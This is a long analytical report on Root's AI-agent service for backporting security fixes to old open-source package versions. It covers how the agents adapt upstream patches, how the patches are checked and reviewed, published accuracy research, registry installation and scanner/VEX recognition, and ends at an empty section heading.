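The last column comes from OSV's *ROOT-APP-NPM-CVE-2025-29927* (2026), dated 4 June 2026. Root patched only 12.3.4, the version immediately before upstream's own fix. Next.js' *v12.3.5* (2025) lists a single core change, the security patch, so upstream had already done almost exactly what Root sells. A team on 12.3.4 could move to 12.3.5 for free with very little risk. Root's copy mainly helps a team that must keep the version number 12.3.4, perhaps because an internal rule or another package requires it.

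A backport would be more useful to a team on 13.1 or 14.0. Upstream fixed only the newest release in each line, so that team has to accept every change between its version and 13.5.9 or 14.2.25. Root says AVR can patch any version, but its record for this CVE lists nothing for those lines. Upstream released no patch for the 11 line. As a workaround, Next.js (2025) tells users of that line to block outside requests that carry the internal header before they reach the application. HeroDevs sells a patched version for some old releases. Debian does not package Next.js, so it offers no distribution update.

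Upstream's first repair also had a flaw. The server attached the secret identifier to all requests that the middleware sent, including those to other companies' servers, as Vulners' *CVE-2025-30218 Next.js may leak x-middleware-subrequest-id to external hosts* explains. An agent that faithfully backported this repair would have backported the leak too. Upstream changed the code again in Next.js 15.2.4 and brought that change to the 12 line in 12.3.6.

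Root says in *Backport Conformance* that it does not assume upstream's fixes are safe, and that it checks whether the imported code creates new vulnerabilities. Root's record for CVE-2025-29927 lists two successive Root releases of 12.3.4 but does not show whether either one avoids the leak, so a customer would have to read the diff to find out.

### How published research systems do it

Researchers have built several systems for the same job and described them in much more detail. *PortGPT* imitates how an experienced developer backports a fix. It splits the fix into *hunks*, or separate blocks of changed lines, and handles them one at a time. Its agent can read any file at any version, look up where a name is defined, and see how the relevant lines have changed since the two versions diverged. The agent also has a tool that compares deleted code with added code to find where a moved passage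 came from.

In the kernel fix with the missing function, the agent starts with the first hunk. It learns from the history that the variable `expr_info` was called `info` in the old version. It finds the function, reads the code around it and writes the hunk with the old name. For the second hunk, the agent uses the history to find the change that created the missing function, and the comparison tool traces that function's code to ten lines in another file. The agent reads those lines and makes the repair there.

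When every hunk fits, *PortGPT* combines them and compiles the result. In another kernel fix, the compiler reported that a data structure had no members called `ses_status` and `ses_lock`. The agent looked up the structure's definition and found a similar member called `status`, with a comment naming the lock that protected it. It substituted `status` and that lock, then compiled again.

Pan and colleagues' system, MIP, runs when a first attempt does not compile. If a name exists in the old code but its type has changed, the compiler's message usually gives the model enough information to correct the error. If the name does not exist, MIP searches both projects for passages that do the same thing. From such a pair, the model can learn that Neovim uses `xmalloc` where Vim uses `ALLOC_ONE`. *Multi-Agent End-to-End Vulnerability Management for Mitigating Recurring Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes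 a similar approach, in which an agent searches the target project for substitutes for missing helper functions.

Zhong and colleagues tested general coding agents rather than a purpose-built system. They gave SWE-agent, a widely used open-source agent, the original fix and both versions of the code, much as Root does with its own agents. SWE-agent solved more of the tasks than Agentless, which runs the same models through a fixed sequence of steps. This supports Root's choice of agents over a fixed sequence, at least for Python, where the difference was clearest.

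*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) also supports dividing the work into separate roles for diagnosis, planning, patch writing and validation. This stops the system from writing a patch before it has enough evidence. It also helps avoid the malformed patches that often result when one agent must both reason about the flaw and produce a correctly formatted diff. If validation fails, another agent works out why and sends specific advice back to the earlier stages.

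Root's design resembles these systems in outline, but outsiders cannot compare the details. *PortGPT* names the models tested, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and its code is public. In its descriptions of AVR, Root does not name its models or explain how it scores complexity, how many failed builds it allows before giving up, or what share of its fixes are backports rather than updates from a distribution or maintainer. Amaral says Root's staff leave the code unchanged in more than four out of five patches. The rest presumably include many of the difficult backports, but Root has not published a breakdown.

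## Checking that a patch removes the flaw and breaks nothing

A backport of text-template's fix might leave the bakery open to attack, break its invoices, or add a flaw that version 1.4.0 never had. According to Gordon, Root runs three automatic checks on every patch, and the patch must pass all of them. One scans the changed code for dangerous patterns and gives it a security score, which must reach a threshold. Another runs known *exploits*, or working attacks, against the package before and after patching. The third runs the package's own tests on both versions and looks for new failures.

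Backports must also meet a conformance framework with five stages. Root first establishes that the old version contains the flaw and identifies the fix to copy. It then documents how it adapted that fix and explains any departure from it. The new code must follow the old version's conventions and change no more than necessary. A second security review checks the code taken from upstream for flaws, and is more thorough when the change is large. The last stage collects evidence from the maintainers' tests, tests for this particular flaw, and an exploit.

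The framework covers some errors that a test run can't reveal, such as a patch for a version that never had the flaw. It is also harder to hold Root to the framework than to a test result. Root says it ships no backport that fails any of the five stages, but also that there is "no single pass/fail metric" and that the result is a judgement on all the evidence. Root's descriptions don't give the threshold for the security score or the share of patches that fail.

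### Stopping one attack without closing the flaw

The exploit check gives the most direct evidence that a patch removes the flaw. With the original text-template 1.4.0, a customer name containing the dangerous characters runs a command on the bakery's server, and with the patched copy it must not. The check catches a patch that is empty or in the wrong place, but it doesn't rule out attacks that the tester didn't try.

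*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) describes a flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library that can unpack archives. A malicious archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library wrote outside the intended folder. The maintainers' 2016 fix rejected any file whose full path did not begin with that folder's path. This stopped `../escape.txt`, so the fix would have passed a test that used only the original attack. But if the folder was `/tmp/x/target`, a file bound for `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` still got through, because its path begins with the same characters. The maintainers closed this route in 2025 by adding a slash to the end of the folder's path before comparing.

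To measure how often AI patches have such gaps, the researchers had one agent attack a program, another patch it, and the attacker try again. They did this for 101 known flaws in Java, C and C++ projects. In 41% of runs, the attacker got past a patch that had already stopped its original exploit. The rate ranged from 31% to 47% across four models from different companies. The true rate may be somewhat lower, since some of the new attacks could be variations on the old ones.

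Those agents never saw the upstream fix, so a backport, which adapts that fix, should introduce fewer gaps. But it inherits any gaps in the upstream fix. For 40 of the 101 flaws, the researchers found an attack that still worked after the official fix. Maintainers later closed 14 of these gaps, one of them after nine and a half years. Root's review of imported code might catch some such gaps. Running new attacks against each patched package, as P2Patch does, would probably catch more. In the study, the full process cost $2.09 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for a single attempt at a patch.

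Many flaws have no public exploit, and for these Root's framework allows a "synthetic" one, which Root makes itself. The same misunderstanding could then shape both the patch and the exploit. An agent might conclude that only curly brackets are dangerous in text-template, write a patch that removes them, and test it with an attack that uses curly brackets. The patch would pass, but an attacker using square brackets would still get in. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) therefore lists questions to ask that include whether the patch's author and its judge are in any way dependent. Root does not say whether different models write its patches and its exploits, or how a patch passes when nobody can produce a working exploit.

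An attack can also fail because the patched package doesn't start, which doesn't show that the flaw is gone. Iranmanesh and colleagues treat such a run as inconclusive and don't count the patch as a success.

### Behaviour that no test covers

Comparing test results before and after the patch is more sensible than requiring every test to pass. Old packages often have tests that fail for unrelated reasons, perhaps because they rely on a web address that no longer exists, so only new failures suggest that the patch broke something. The comparison can't detect damage to behaviour that the tests don't cover.

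*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool's patch for a crash in the programming language PHP. PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an array. The patch made the function stop with an error when either endpoint was not text. This blocked the exploit and passed all of PHP's existing tests, but it also caused errors for valid mixed endpoints such as `range(9.9, '0')`, which should count down from 9.9. PHP's developers fixed the flaw without that side effect and added a test for it.

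*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) used developers' tests of this kind to grade AI patches for 112 bugs. Patches from Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model tested, passed the projects' old tests in 94.6% of cases, but passed the tests that developers had added with the official fix in only 60.7%. Passing the old tests is therefore weak evidence that a patch is good.

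A project's ordinary tests do catch some bad patches. In *Vul4Py*, Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 119 AI patches for Python flaws. All had passed an exploit test, but the projects' ordinary tests rejected 15. The researchers judged 98 of the remaining 104 equivalent to the developers' own patches. This result is much better than Le and colleagues', probably because the exploit test here was the developers' new security test.

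This matters for Root because anyone making a backport can see any test that upstream wrote for its fix. Root's framework calls for tests "added or adapted" to cover the flaw, and adapting upstream's test is probably the most informative check. But there is often no test to adapt. Of the 634 backports of C and C++ fixes that Yang and colleagues collected, only 179 involved a change to any test file.

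### Flaws that the patch adds

Root's scan looks for patterns such as command injection, where a program passes a user's text to the operating system as a command. It should detect a hurried patch to text-template that did this. But *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) explains that a scanner can detect only the kinds of flaw and the functions it is built to recognise. That study combined several scanners by majority vote to reduce false alarms, but the vote discarded six warnings about insecure code that patches had added. Four of the six concerned patches written by human developers.

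A scan would probably miss a mistake like the leak in Next.js's first repair, because attaching a header to a request is normal. Someone has to check where the requests go, which is the purpose of the framework's second security review.

### What Root's staff do

Root has described the human role in two ways. On 6 February 2026, Amaral wrote that people review each patch and its report, then approve it, reject it or ask for changes, adding, "We don't ship without human review." On 25 February, Gordon wrote that an AI agent, the Security Analyst, reviews every patch and is responsible for "the final quality gate". In this account, the agent sends a patch for "deeper human inspection" when it is unusually complex or the agent has low confidence in it.

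Judging by the workload, both could be true. Amaral says Root produces hundreds of CVE fixes a day, of which 20 or more are new backports. The rest presumably reuse Root's existing patches or come from distributions. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) puts human review at 16 minutes per patch. At that rate, one person could review 20 backports in a little over five hours. Reviewing 300 fixes would take 80 hours, a full day's work for ten people, and Root has about 25 employees.

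Most likely, a person approves each new backport, often quickly, and studies the ones that the agent flags, while reused patches go out without another review. Gordon's word "deeper" fits this reading because it implies there is also a shallower review. Alternatively, Root may have relaxed its rule during February. A customer who needs a person's approval should ask to see it in the record for each patch.

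Amaral's "more than four in five" counts patches that staff did not edit, not patches that nobody reviewed, a distinction that press reports on the acquisition blurred. The figure also doesn't measure accuracy, because reviewers may leave a patch unedited either because it is correct or because they missed a flaw in it.

### How often AI backports are correct

Published tests of backporting allow a rough check on Root's figure. *PortGPT* reports tests of its system on 1,815 fixes for the Linux kernel and 146 harder ones from 34 programs in C, C++ and Go. Yang and colleagues later tested the same system on their own set of 634 fixes. The figures below all come from runs using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A backport counted as correct if it matched the maintainers' own or if human reviewers accepted the differences.

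| What the old version needed | 1,815 Linux fixes | 146 harder fixes | Yang and colleagues' 634 fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fix unchanged | 100% | None in the set | 85.2% |
| The fix in a new position | 98.2% | 100% | 74.4% |
| New names or similar edits | 80.4% | 77.6% | 49.4% |
| New logic or structure | 54.5% | 43.6% | 24.0% |
| All fixes | 89.1% | 62.3% | 66.4% |

The overall share of correct patches depends largely on the mix of easy and hard cases. Among the package backports that Zhong and colleagues classified, nearly half reused the fix unchanged and about a fifth needed new logic or structure. Applying the rates for the Linux fixes to that mix gives 89% correct, while applying the rates for Yang and colleagues' fixes gives 68%. "More than four in five" is between those figures, so it is a plausible share for patches that need no editing. Root's backports are probably harder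 than that mix, but Root may also use better models.

A better model barely helped *PortGPT*, which solved 92 of the 146 harder cases with GPT-5 and 91 with GPT-4o. *PortGPT* also handled nine of 18 Linux security fixes that had previously failed to transfer to an older kernel series, and the kernel's maintainers reviewed and merged all nine. Their acceptance is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because they look after the code.

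Yang and colleagues could run an exploit and a developer's test for 45 of their cases. *PortGPT*'s backport passed both in 36. When the researchers gave the system the error messages from its failures and up to four rounds of corrections, the total rose to 37. Root's agents also retry until a patch succeeds, but this result suggests that retrying fixes few of the hard cases.

The closest published test to Root's work is Zhong and colleagues' BackportBench, which has 202 tasks from PyPI, Maven and npm and checks each result by running tests. Zhong and colleagues found that agents did better than older tools, especially on changes to logic or structure, but that performance varied between programming languages. Good results on Python packages would therefore be weak evidence of good results on npm. The benchmark is public, so Root could run AVR on it and publish the score.

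### Patches written without a fix to copy

In most research on AI patching, the task is harder because the system gets a description of the flaw but not upstream's fix. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, was harder still. In the 2025 final, the teams' systems had to find planted flaws in 54 million lines of code and patch them without human help.

ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA gives the rates as 86% found and 68% patched, which fits a total of 63 flaws. DARPA officials have also given the total as 70, which would lower the rates to 77% and 61%. With either total, the teams patched 80% of the flaws they found.

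These results are pooled, so a flaw counts as patched if any team patched it. The most successful team's record is more useful for judging automatic checks. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the team's own account, reports that the team submitted patches for 42 flaws after they passed its checks. The organisers inspected the patches by hand and gave credit for 31, or about three quarters. They did not explain why the other 11 fell short, but *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that a patch had to be correct as well as stop the exploit and pass the tests.

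Researchers who re-test AI patches find similar or larger gaps. Yu and colleagues tried three AI repair systems on 209 flaws. More than 40% of the patches that stopped the exploit and passed the old tests failed the developers' new tests. In Le and colleagues' study, about a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the exploit failed the developers' new tests. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that checking only whether a patch stops the exploit overstates success by a factor of 1.83 on average.

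A patch that fails a developer's test may still close the flaw. The AI patch for PHP closed the flaw but broke something else. Other patches fail because the test is too strict. The tests in PatchEval, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, were revised in July 2026 because some accepted only one way of writing the fix. PatchEval's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2025) records that GPT-5.6-sol repaired 193 of 230 flaws (83.9%) on the revised version.

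Root's agents should do better than these figures suggest, because they start from a fix that works. Le and colleagues saw this effect by accident in two runs. In one, an agent found upstream's fix on the web, and in the other, it found a closely related fix in the project's history. Each copied the approach and passed both the exploit test and the developers' new test. A benchmark has to treat this as a leak, but Root's agents normally work this way. The finding that a bad patch can pass both an exploit test and an old test suite still applies to Root.

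### The 99.9% success rate

*How Root Patches Actually Work* (Amaral, 2025) claims a "99.9% success rate across thousands of patch deployments in customer environments" but does not define success. The word "deployments" suggests that Root counted installations that went smoothly, perhaps those that no customer had to reverse. By that measure, a patch that installed smoothly would count as a success even if it left the flaw open.

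Root produced the figure itself. The post gives no method or count of failures, and neither it nor Root's later accounts of its checks cite an outside audit. The claim also dates from August 2025, when Amaral wrote that Root's security engineers developed the fixes, so it is weak evidence about patches written by AI agents. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one patch in 1,000 is faulty, someone would have to properly examine about 3,000 randomly chosen patches and find none faulty.

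Even if the rate were right, Root produces so many patches that a steady number would be bad. The table uses 300 fixes a day for Root's "hundreds".

| Share of patches that are faulty | Out of 300 fixes a day | Out of 20 new backports a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 110 a year | 7 a year |
| 1% | 1,100 a year | 73 a year |
| 5% | 5,500 a year | 365 a year |

The column for new backports probably better indicates how many separate mistakes Root would make, since many of the 300 fixes reuse an earlier patch. But each mistake reaches every customer who receives that patch. If one patch in 1,000 is faulty and the faults are independent, a company that installs 200 different patches has an 18% chance of installing at least one faulty patch. If one in 100 is faulty, the chance is 87%.

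### How a customer can check a patch

Few customers will examine every patch, but it is worth doing for packages that handle logins, payments or text from strangers. Root gives customers the diff, the test results and an account of how it adapted the fix. A clean scanner report is no substitute, since it may only reflect Root's own statement that the flaw is gone. The bakery's developer could check the patched text-template as follows:

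1. **Compare the diff with upstream's fix.** Every part of the fix should appear in Root's version, or Root's notes should explain why it is missing. The developer should also look for later corrections to upstream's fix, such as the one Next.js needed.
2. **Run an exploit on the original package, the patched one and the original again.** It should work, fail and work again, a sequence that *The History Is the Detector* (2026) uses for AI patches. An exploit that fails on the original proves nothing. If there is no exploit, the first and fourth steps matter more.
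3. **Vary the attack.** The developer could put the dangerous characters in the delivery address, or encode them differently.
4. **Run the package's tests on both versions.** This should include any test that upstream added with its fix, adapted to the old version's names if necessary.
5. **Try the application itself.** An invoice for a customer called O'Brien would show whether the patch now rejects harmless punctuation along with the dangerous characters.

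## Installing patched packages and making scanners recognise them

Root delivers its patched packages from its own registry, `pkg.root.io`. A customer can set a package manager to download from there, or run `rootio_patcher`, an open-source tool that finds which of a project's packages Root has patched and switches the project to the patched copies. Root's *Getting Started with RLC* gives instructions for Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, .NET and PHP. (RLC stands for Root Library Catalog, Root's name for the registry.)

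Anyone can run the patcher to see which fixes exist. To download them, a customer needs a subscription and an access token, a secret that the package manager sends with each request. The npm commands in Root's *JavaScript* guide write the token to a file in the project folder, where a developer could easily publish it along with the code. An earlier guide from Root warned against this.

### An example in npm

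Root's example repairs version 1.6.0 of axios, the web-request library. The developer first sets npm's registry to `pkg.root.io/npm/` and adds the token. Running `rootio_patcher npm remediate` then previews the changes, and adding `--dry-run=false` makes them. In Root's example, `package.json`, the file that lists the project's dependencies, gains this entry:

```json
"overrides": { "axios": "npm:@rootio/axios@1.6.0" }
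```

The override in `package.json` tells npm to install `@rootio/axios` wherever another package asks for axios. The file's list of direct dependencies points axios to the same patched copy for the application's own use. The developer then runs `npm install`. The bakery would need only the override, because its own code never uses text-template.

The developer has changed the dependency declarations but not the application's code, which still imports axios under the old name. Root's *Library Catalog* calls these packages "drop-in replacements", which is true of the code, but Root's promise that "No dependency declarations change" is wrong in this case.

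### Whether the version number changes

Root's catalogue and public records show patched versions with a suffix, although Root tells customers that "the version string stays the same". Both are true for some package managers, because the developer's files keep the old version number while the installed package has a new one.

| Package manager | Developer's files | Installed package |
|---|---|---|
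| pip (Python) | `requests==2.31.0`, unchanged | requests 2.31.0+root.io.3 |
| npm (JavaScript) | An added override | @rootio/bootstrap 3.4.1-root.io.1 |
| Maven (Java) | A new group name and version | A renamed copy with a new version |
| Gradle (Java) | commons-lang3 3.12.0, unchanged | commons-lang3 3.12.0-root.io.5 |
| Go | An added `replace` line | golang.org/x/net v0.17.0-rootio.1 |

Python comes closest to Root's description. Its version rules treat anything after a plus sign as a local label, and a pin without a label accepts any label. Chainguard relies on the same rule, so that the pin `werkzeug==3.0.2` installs its patched 3.0.2+cgr.1. (Root's catalogue shows the Python suffix after a dot, as in `2.31.0.root.io.3`, which is not a valid Python version number. Root's public records use the plus sign.)

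The plus sign also makes pip choose Root's copy over the original. Pip collects candidates from both Root's registry and PyPI and takes the highest version that fits, and it ranks a labelled version slightly above the same version without a label. If the developer had written `requests>=2.31.0`, pip would normally install the newest release from PyPI, without Root's patch. Root's earlier guide describes its registry as "checked first", with PyPI as the fallback, but pip does not search registries in order.

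An unchanged pin no longer guarantees the same code on every install, because `requests==2.31.0` might install Root's third release today and its fourth next month. A team that wants that guarantee has to include Root's suffix in the pin.

npm ignores anything after a plus sign when it compares versions, so Root uses a hyphen there. npm reads a hyphen as the mark of a trial release that comes before the finished one, which means an ordinary pin on 3.4.1 will not select 3.4.1-root.io.1. The override has to name the patched version exactly. Root says it renames its npm packages because the npm registry does not let it publish under the original names. That is true of the public registry, but Root runs its own and could use any name there.

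Maven looks for one exact version, so the patcher rewrites the package's group name and version in the project's configuration. For Gradle, another Java build tool, Root provides a plugin that substitutes the patched package during each build. In both cases, the installed version number shows that Root has patched the package. Root also says Java packages resolve "transparently by version", but does not explain what this means for a Maven user who only redirects downloads to Root's registry. A request for version 3.12.0 must then return either the original file or a patched file with the same version number. Root recommends using the patcher for Maven instead.

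In Go, the patcher records the substitution in the project's own files by adding a `replace` line to `go.mod`, which lists the project's dependencies. Root's *Go* gives an example in which this line makes Go fetch v0.17.0-rootio.1 from Root's registry whenever the build requires v0.17.0 of the networking package `golang.org/x/net`.

### Indirect dependencies

The bakery's vulnerable package, text-template, is an indirect dependency. npm's *lock file* records the exact version and checksum of every package in the tree, so Root's patcher can find text-template and add an override. A simple override replaces every copy of a package. If another part of the bakery's application used text-template 3.0.0, the override would force that part back to 1.4.0, so the developer would have to restrict the override to the old version.

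With pip, the patcher replaces vulnerable packages with Root's copies, whether they are direct or indirect dependencies. It only works on packages that are already installed, so the team has to run it again after each fresh installation. With Maven, the patched copy has a new group name and looks like an unrelated library, so the original could be installed beside it. The patcher adds exclusions to prevent this.

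A Go `replace` line covers the whole build, including indirect dependencies. However, the patcher skips packages that a project has pinned to an unreleased commit, and it cannot patch Go's standard library, which comes with the language. For flaws in the standard library, Root recommends upgrading Go and points out that Go's maintainers take great care not to break existing programs.

Overrides and `replace` lines take effect only in the project that contains them. If the bakery published its order form as a package, everyone who installed it would still get the original text-template.

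### Checksums and packages without a patch

Root's packages, like Chainguard's, don't match the checksums a project recorded for the original packages, so they fail the checksum check. Root's guides for JavaScript, Python and Java all describe these errors as "expected". A package altered by an attacker would produce the same error, so a team should not get used to ignoring it or switch the check off. It is safer to regenerate the lock file once, confirm that only the intended packages have changed, and keep the check on afterwards.

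The Go patcher does much of this automatically. It writes the new checksums into the project, and Go checks every later download against them. For the first download, it skips Go's public checksum database, which has no record of Root's private packages, so the team relies on Root to supply the right file.

When Root has no patched copy of a package, its registry supplies the original from npm, PyPI or Maven Central. Installation succeeds either way, so it does not show that the package has been patched. Even for packages labelled "Root Secured" in its catalogue, Root promises fixes only for known flaws of critical or high severity.

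A team can run the patcher's preview in its automated build and stop the build if the preview finds something. But Root's ready-made check stops a build only when Root has a patch that the project has not applied, so a project with many flaws that Root has not patched would still pass.

Customers can exclude a Root patch that breaks their build, although Root's comparison with public registries lists breaking changes as "None". In the example for Gradle, the fifth patched release of commons-lang3 breaks a build and the customer goes back to the fourth.

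### Container images and the Aikido products

Container images are the easiest to switch. The developer changes `python:3.12-slim` to `cr.root.io/python:3.12-slim` in the file that describes the image, signs in and rebuilds. As with Python packages, the same label can later refer to different contents. SiliconANGLE reports Root's claim that BigID, a data security firm, used this method to clear more than 1,000 vulnerabilities from six images in two weeks without leaving Debian and Ubuntu.

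Aikido's customers can instead get Root's images from `docker.aikido.io`. Aikido's AutoFix feature suggests one of these images when a scan finds flaws that the image would fix. In August 2026, Aikido added a way for customers' own programs to request a hardened image, according to Releasebot's *Aikido Release Notes* (2026).

AutoFix also offers TuxCare's patched packages, according to Aikido's *AutoFix for Open Source Deps*. Aikido listed Aikido Libraries among the new features in its release notes of 28 July, four weeks after the acquisition. Root directs customers to `pkg.root.io` in its documentation.

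The package names have begun to change. OSV's record for the Bootstrap flaw, dated 16 July, lists the fix twice, as `@rootio/bootstrap` 3.4.1-root.io.1 and as `bootstrap` 3.4.1-aikido.1. Since Aikido does not own the name "bootstrap" on the public npm registry, it presumably serves the second copy from a private registry. Developers would then not have to switch to a renamed package, but they would still have to specify the new version number.

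### Why scanners still report patched packages

Root's backports can cause the same false alarm as Debian's Heartbleed fix. The public record for text-template's flaw would mark every version before 3.0.0 as vulnerable. If Root's copy keeps the name text-template and is numbered 1.4.0-root.io.1, a scanner that checks only names and versions will still report it as vulnerable even though the faulty lines are gone.

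Chainguard warns that Grype, an open-source scanner, misses the patch when it scans a Python project's source folder, because it reads the pinned version there, which hasn't changed. Scanning the installed packages avoids this. The same advice should apply to Root's Python packages, which also leave the pinned version unchanged.

A *VEX statement* can correct the scanner's report. According to Root's *VEX Statements*, each one names the CVE, the package or image, the status and the reason for it. The customer gives the VEX file to the scanner, for example with `grype <image> --vex vex.json`, and the scanner hides findings marked `fixed` or `not_affected`. Trivy, another open-source scanner, applies a statement only if the package identifier in it matches the one in the scan, so a statement about `@rootio/axios` does not hide findings for the original `axios`.

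Alternatively, the scanner's makers can add Root's public feed of OSV records, so customers do not have to pass files around. Root's *Scanner Compatibility* lists 13 scanners that recognise its patches with "no configuration required", including Trivy and Grype. But both will report patched flaws unless they receive Root's VEX statements, according to Root's own explanation of VEX.

The scanners' own documents suggest that support is partial. Trivy's *Root.io* page labels the feature experimental and warns that results may be inaccurate. The page covers system packages from Debian, Ubuntu and Alpine, which Trivy recognises by Root's version suffix, but does not mention npm or PyPI. According to Amaral's *When Scanners Fail* (2025), Sysdig, OX, Orca and Jit got Root's feed through Trivy, so not all 13 entries on Root's list are independent endorsements.

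In January 2026, a Root employee asked for Root's feed, which then held about 9,000 records, to be added to Grype. In *Add Root IO vulnerability data provider*, chait-slim proposed that packages whose names begin with `rootio-` be matched only against Root's records. The request was still open after a test on 28 January failed Grype's quality check. Grype's makers may have accepted it since, which would explain the tick for Grype on Root's list.

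### Reading one of Root's OSV records

An OSV record describes the vulnerable versions of a package as a range, with events that mark where a flaw was "introduced" and "fixed". To check a version, a tool goes through these events from the lowest version to the highest. Each "introduced" event at or below the version being checked switches its status to vulnerable, and each "fixed" event at or below it switches the status back.

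OSV's record for the flaw in mcp has one "introduced" event, at 0, and 15 "fixed" events, one for each patched release. The lowest fix is 1.0.0+root.io.1. Every version from there up counts as fixed because no later event reintroduces the flaw, so the other 14 fixes have no effect on the result.

| Version checked | Result under the range | Actual state |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0, original | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
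| 1.2.0, original | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| 1.2.0+root.io.1 | Not vulnerable | Patched, with two later Root releases |
| 1.2.0+root.io.3 | Not vulnerable | Patched |

The second row would be a serious error if a scanner applied the range to the original `mcp` package. To prevent that, the record applies to `rootio-mcp`, a package name that upstream does not use. The separate name does not solve the problem in the third row. If Root's first patch for 1.2.0 was incomplete and its third patch corrected it, the record would still mark the first patch as fixed. Root could avoid this by giving each old version its own pair of events, such as introduced at 1.2.0 and fixed at 1.2.0+root.io.3.

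A developer who keeps an unchanged pin requests `mcp` from Root's registry, not `rootio-mcp`. A scanner that looks up Root's records only by the `rootio-` prefix may therefore keep reporting the patched copy as vulnerable. To recognise that copy, the scanner has to use the suffix as well.

The second entry in the newer Bootstrap record uses the plain name `bootstrap` instead of a separate one and lists the fix at 3.4.1-aikido.1. Only the label "Root:npm", in place of the usual "npm", distinguishes this entry from the original package. npm treats a version with a hyphen as a prerelease, so it ranks the unpatched 3.4.1 above 3.4.1-aikido.1. A scanner that ignored the label and used npm's ordering would mark the original Bootstrap 3.4.1 as safe.

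### When a scanner wrongly stays silent

A false alarm wastes time, but a *false negative*, where a scanner doesn't report a real flaw, can leave an application open to attack without anyone knowing. A VEX statement can cause a false negative because it is the supplier's own claim and may be wrong. DefectDojo, a tool for managing scanner findings, calls VEX "a suppression signal, not a finding source". If Root's patch for text-template left an attack open, Root's VEX statement would still hide the finding.

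Customers should also check how many findings a VEX file marks `fixed` and how many it marks `not_affected`. Root uses `fixed` when it has changed the code, and `not_affected` when the vulnerable code is still there but Root judges that attackers cannot exploit it in that package or image. Root's descriptions conflict on how widely it uses `not_affected`. It tells customers that the findings left after VEX are "genuinely unaddressed", but also that its VEX statements assert "non-exploitability of any remaining known findings".

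Snyk's scanner is not on Root's compatibility list. For Snyk users, Root's *VEX Reports* suggests a command that makes the scanner ignore the finding until 31 December 2099. If a later installation restored the original package, perhaps because the subscription had ended, the command could keep hiding a real flaw for decades. An expiry date a few months away would make somebody check again.

In a test of Root's feed in Grype, six findings disappeared from two of Root's images, all for Ubuntu packages with ordinary names and version numbers, such as `libc6` 2.35-0ubuntu3.11. The reviewer wrote that they "don't look like RootIO packages to me" and asked for an explanation. The findings may have been false alarms, as chait-slim had labelled them, but nothing in the names or version numbers showed that Root had changed the packages.

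Scanners can also miss flaws in a renamed package even if the supplier has made no statement about them. Ordinary vulnerability databases list flaws under text-template, not `@rootio/text-template`. When a researcher finds a new flaw in text-template, a scanner that relies on those databases may report nothing for Root's copy until Root publishes its own record.

Aikido now sells both the patch and a scanner that reports whether the flaw is gone. Customers can guard against a mistake shared by both by occasionally running a different scanner without Root's feed or VEX files. That scan will produce false alarms, but each one should correspond to a patch they can look up. For renamed packages, they would have to look up the original name and version by hand.

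### What the SBOM and provenance record prove

An SBOM lists the software a team is running. During Log4Shell, a company with complete SBOMs could have searched them for Log4j instead of opening archive files on every server. For a patched package, the SBOM needs to include Root's suffix or new name, because the entry "text-template 1.4.0" alone doesn't show whether the package has been patched.

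Root says the provenance record includes which system built the package and when, the source code and patch used, the build settings and the test results. Checking the signed record would reveal whether someone had swapped the package between Root's registry and the bakery.

Root tells customers that they don't have to take its word that a CVE is fixed, because "provenance gives you the proof to check". Customers can examine the provenance record, but Root itself ran the tests and recorded the results. If a test missed a way to attack text-template, the record would still accurately show that the test had passed.

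Root aims for Level 2 of SLSA, a set of industry guidelines for protecting software while it is built and distributed. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and signed provenance, a record of which process built the package. These requirements mainly protect a package from changes after the build. Level 3 adds protection against tampering during the build. In the Ultralytics attack, the project's own build process produced the malicious releases, so signed provenance naming that process would have been accurate.

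## How quickly patches arrive compared with attacks

According to reports on the acquisition, Root makes a patch in 15 to 40 minutes. The bakery's server is vulnerable for much longer, from the moment the flaw in text-template becomes public until repaired code is running. First, the package's maintainers have to publish a fix. Root then has to adapt it to version 1.4.0, the developer has to install and test the patched copy, and the new build has to replace the old one on the server.

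Teams can easily forget the last step of patching. According to *Broccoli2Shell* (2026), a website about the Brotli flaw, a running program keeps the old code until somebody restarts it. A container keeps it until somebody rebuilds and redeploys the image.

### A timeline for the bakery

Suppose text-template's maintainers announce the flaw and release the fix together. Root's agents take 45 minutes and a reviewer takes another 15. Aikido's *10 Best CVE Remediation Tools for 2026* (2026) describes daily *pull requests* (proposed changes that a developer can accept), so the patch reaches the bakery's project within 24 hours. The bakery's next scheduled release is 72 hours later. Each later column in the table changes one of these assumptions.

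| Step | Root takes an hour | Root takes seven days | The developer backports by hand in two weeks | Upstream takes 27 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to upstream fix | 0 hours | 0 hours | 0 hours | 648 hours |
| Fix to backport | 1 hour | 168 hours | 336 hours | 1 hour |
| Backport to installation | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Installation to deployment | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
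| Total | 97 hours | 264 hours | 432 hours | 745 hours |

In the first column, the bakery spends 72 of the 97 hours waiting for its own release, so cutting Root's time from an hour to a minute would hardly help. Root still saves the bakery two weeks compared with backporting by hand.

A fast patch helps a team more if it can deploy quickly. If the developer ran Root's patcher as soon as the patch appeared, finished testing within an hour and deployed two hours later, the server would be safe after four hours. Larger companies can't always do this. GitLab's *Vulnerability Resolution SLAs* calls for emergency maintenance for critical flaws, but allows exceptions where GitLab has agreed maintenance windows with customers.

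### What Root's minutes measure

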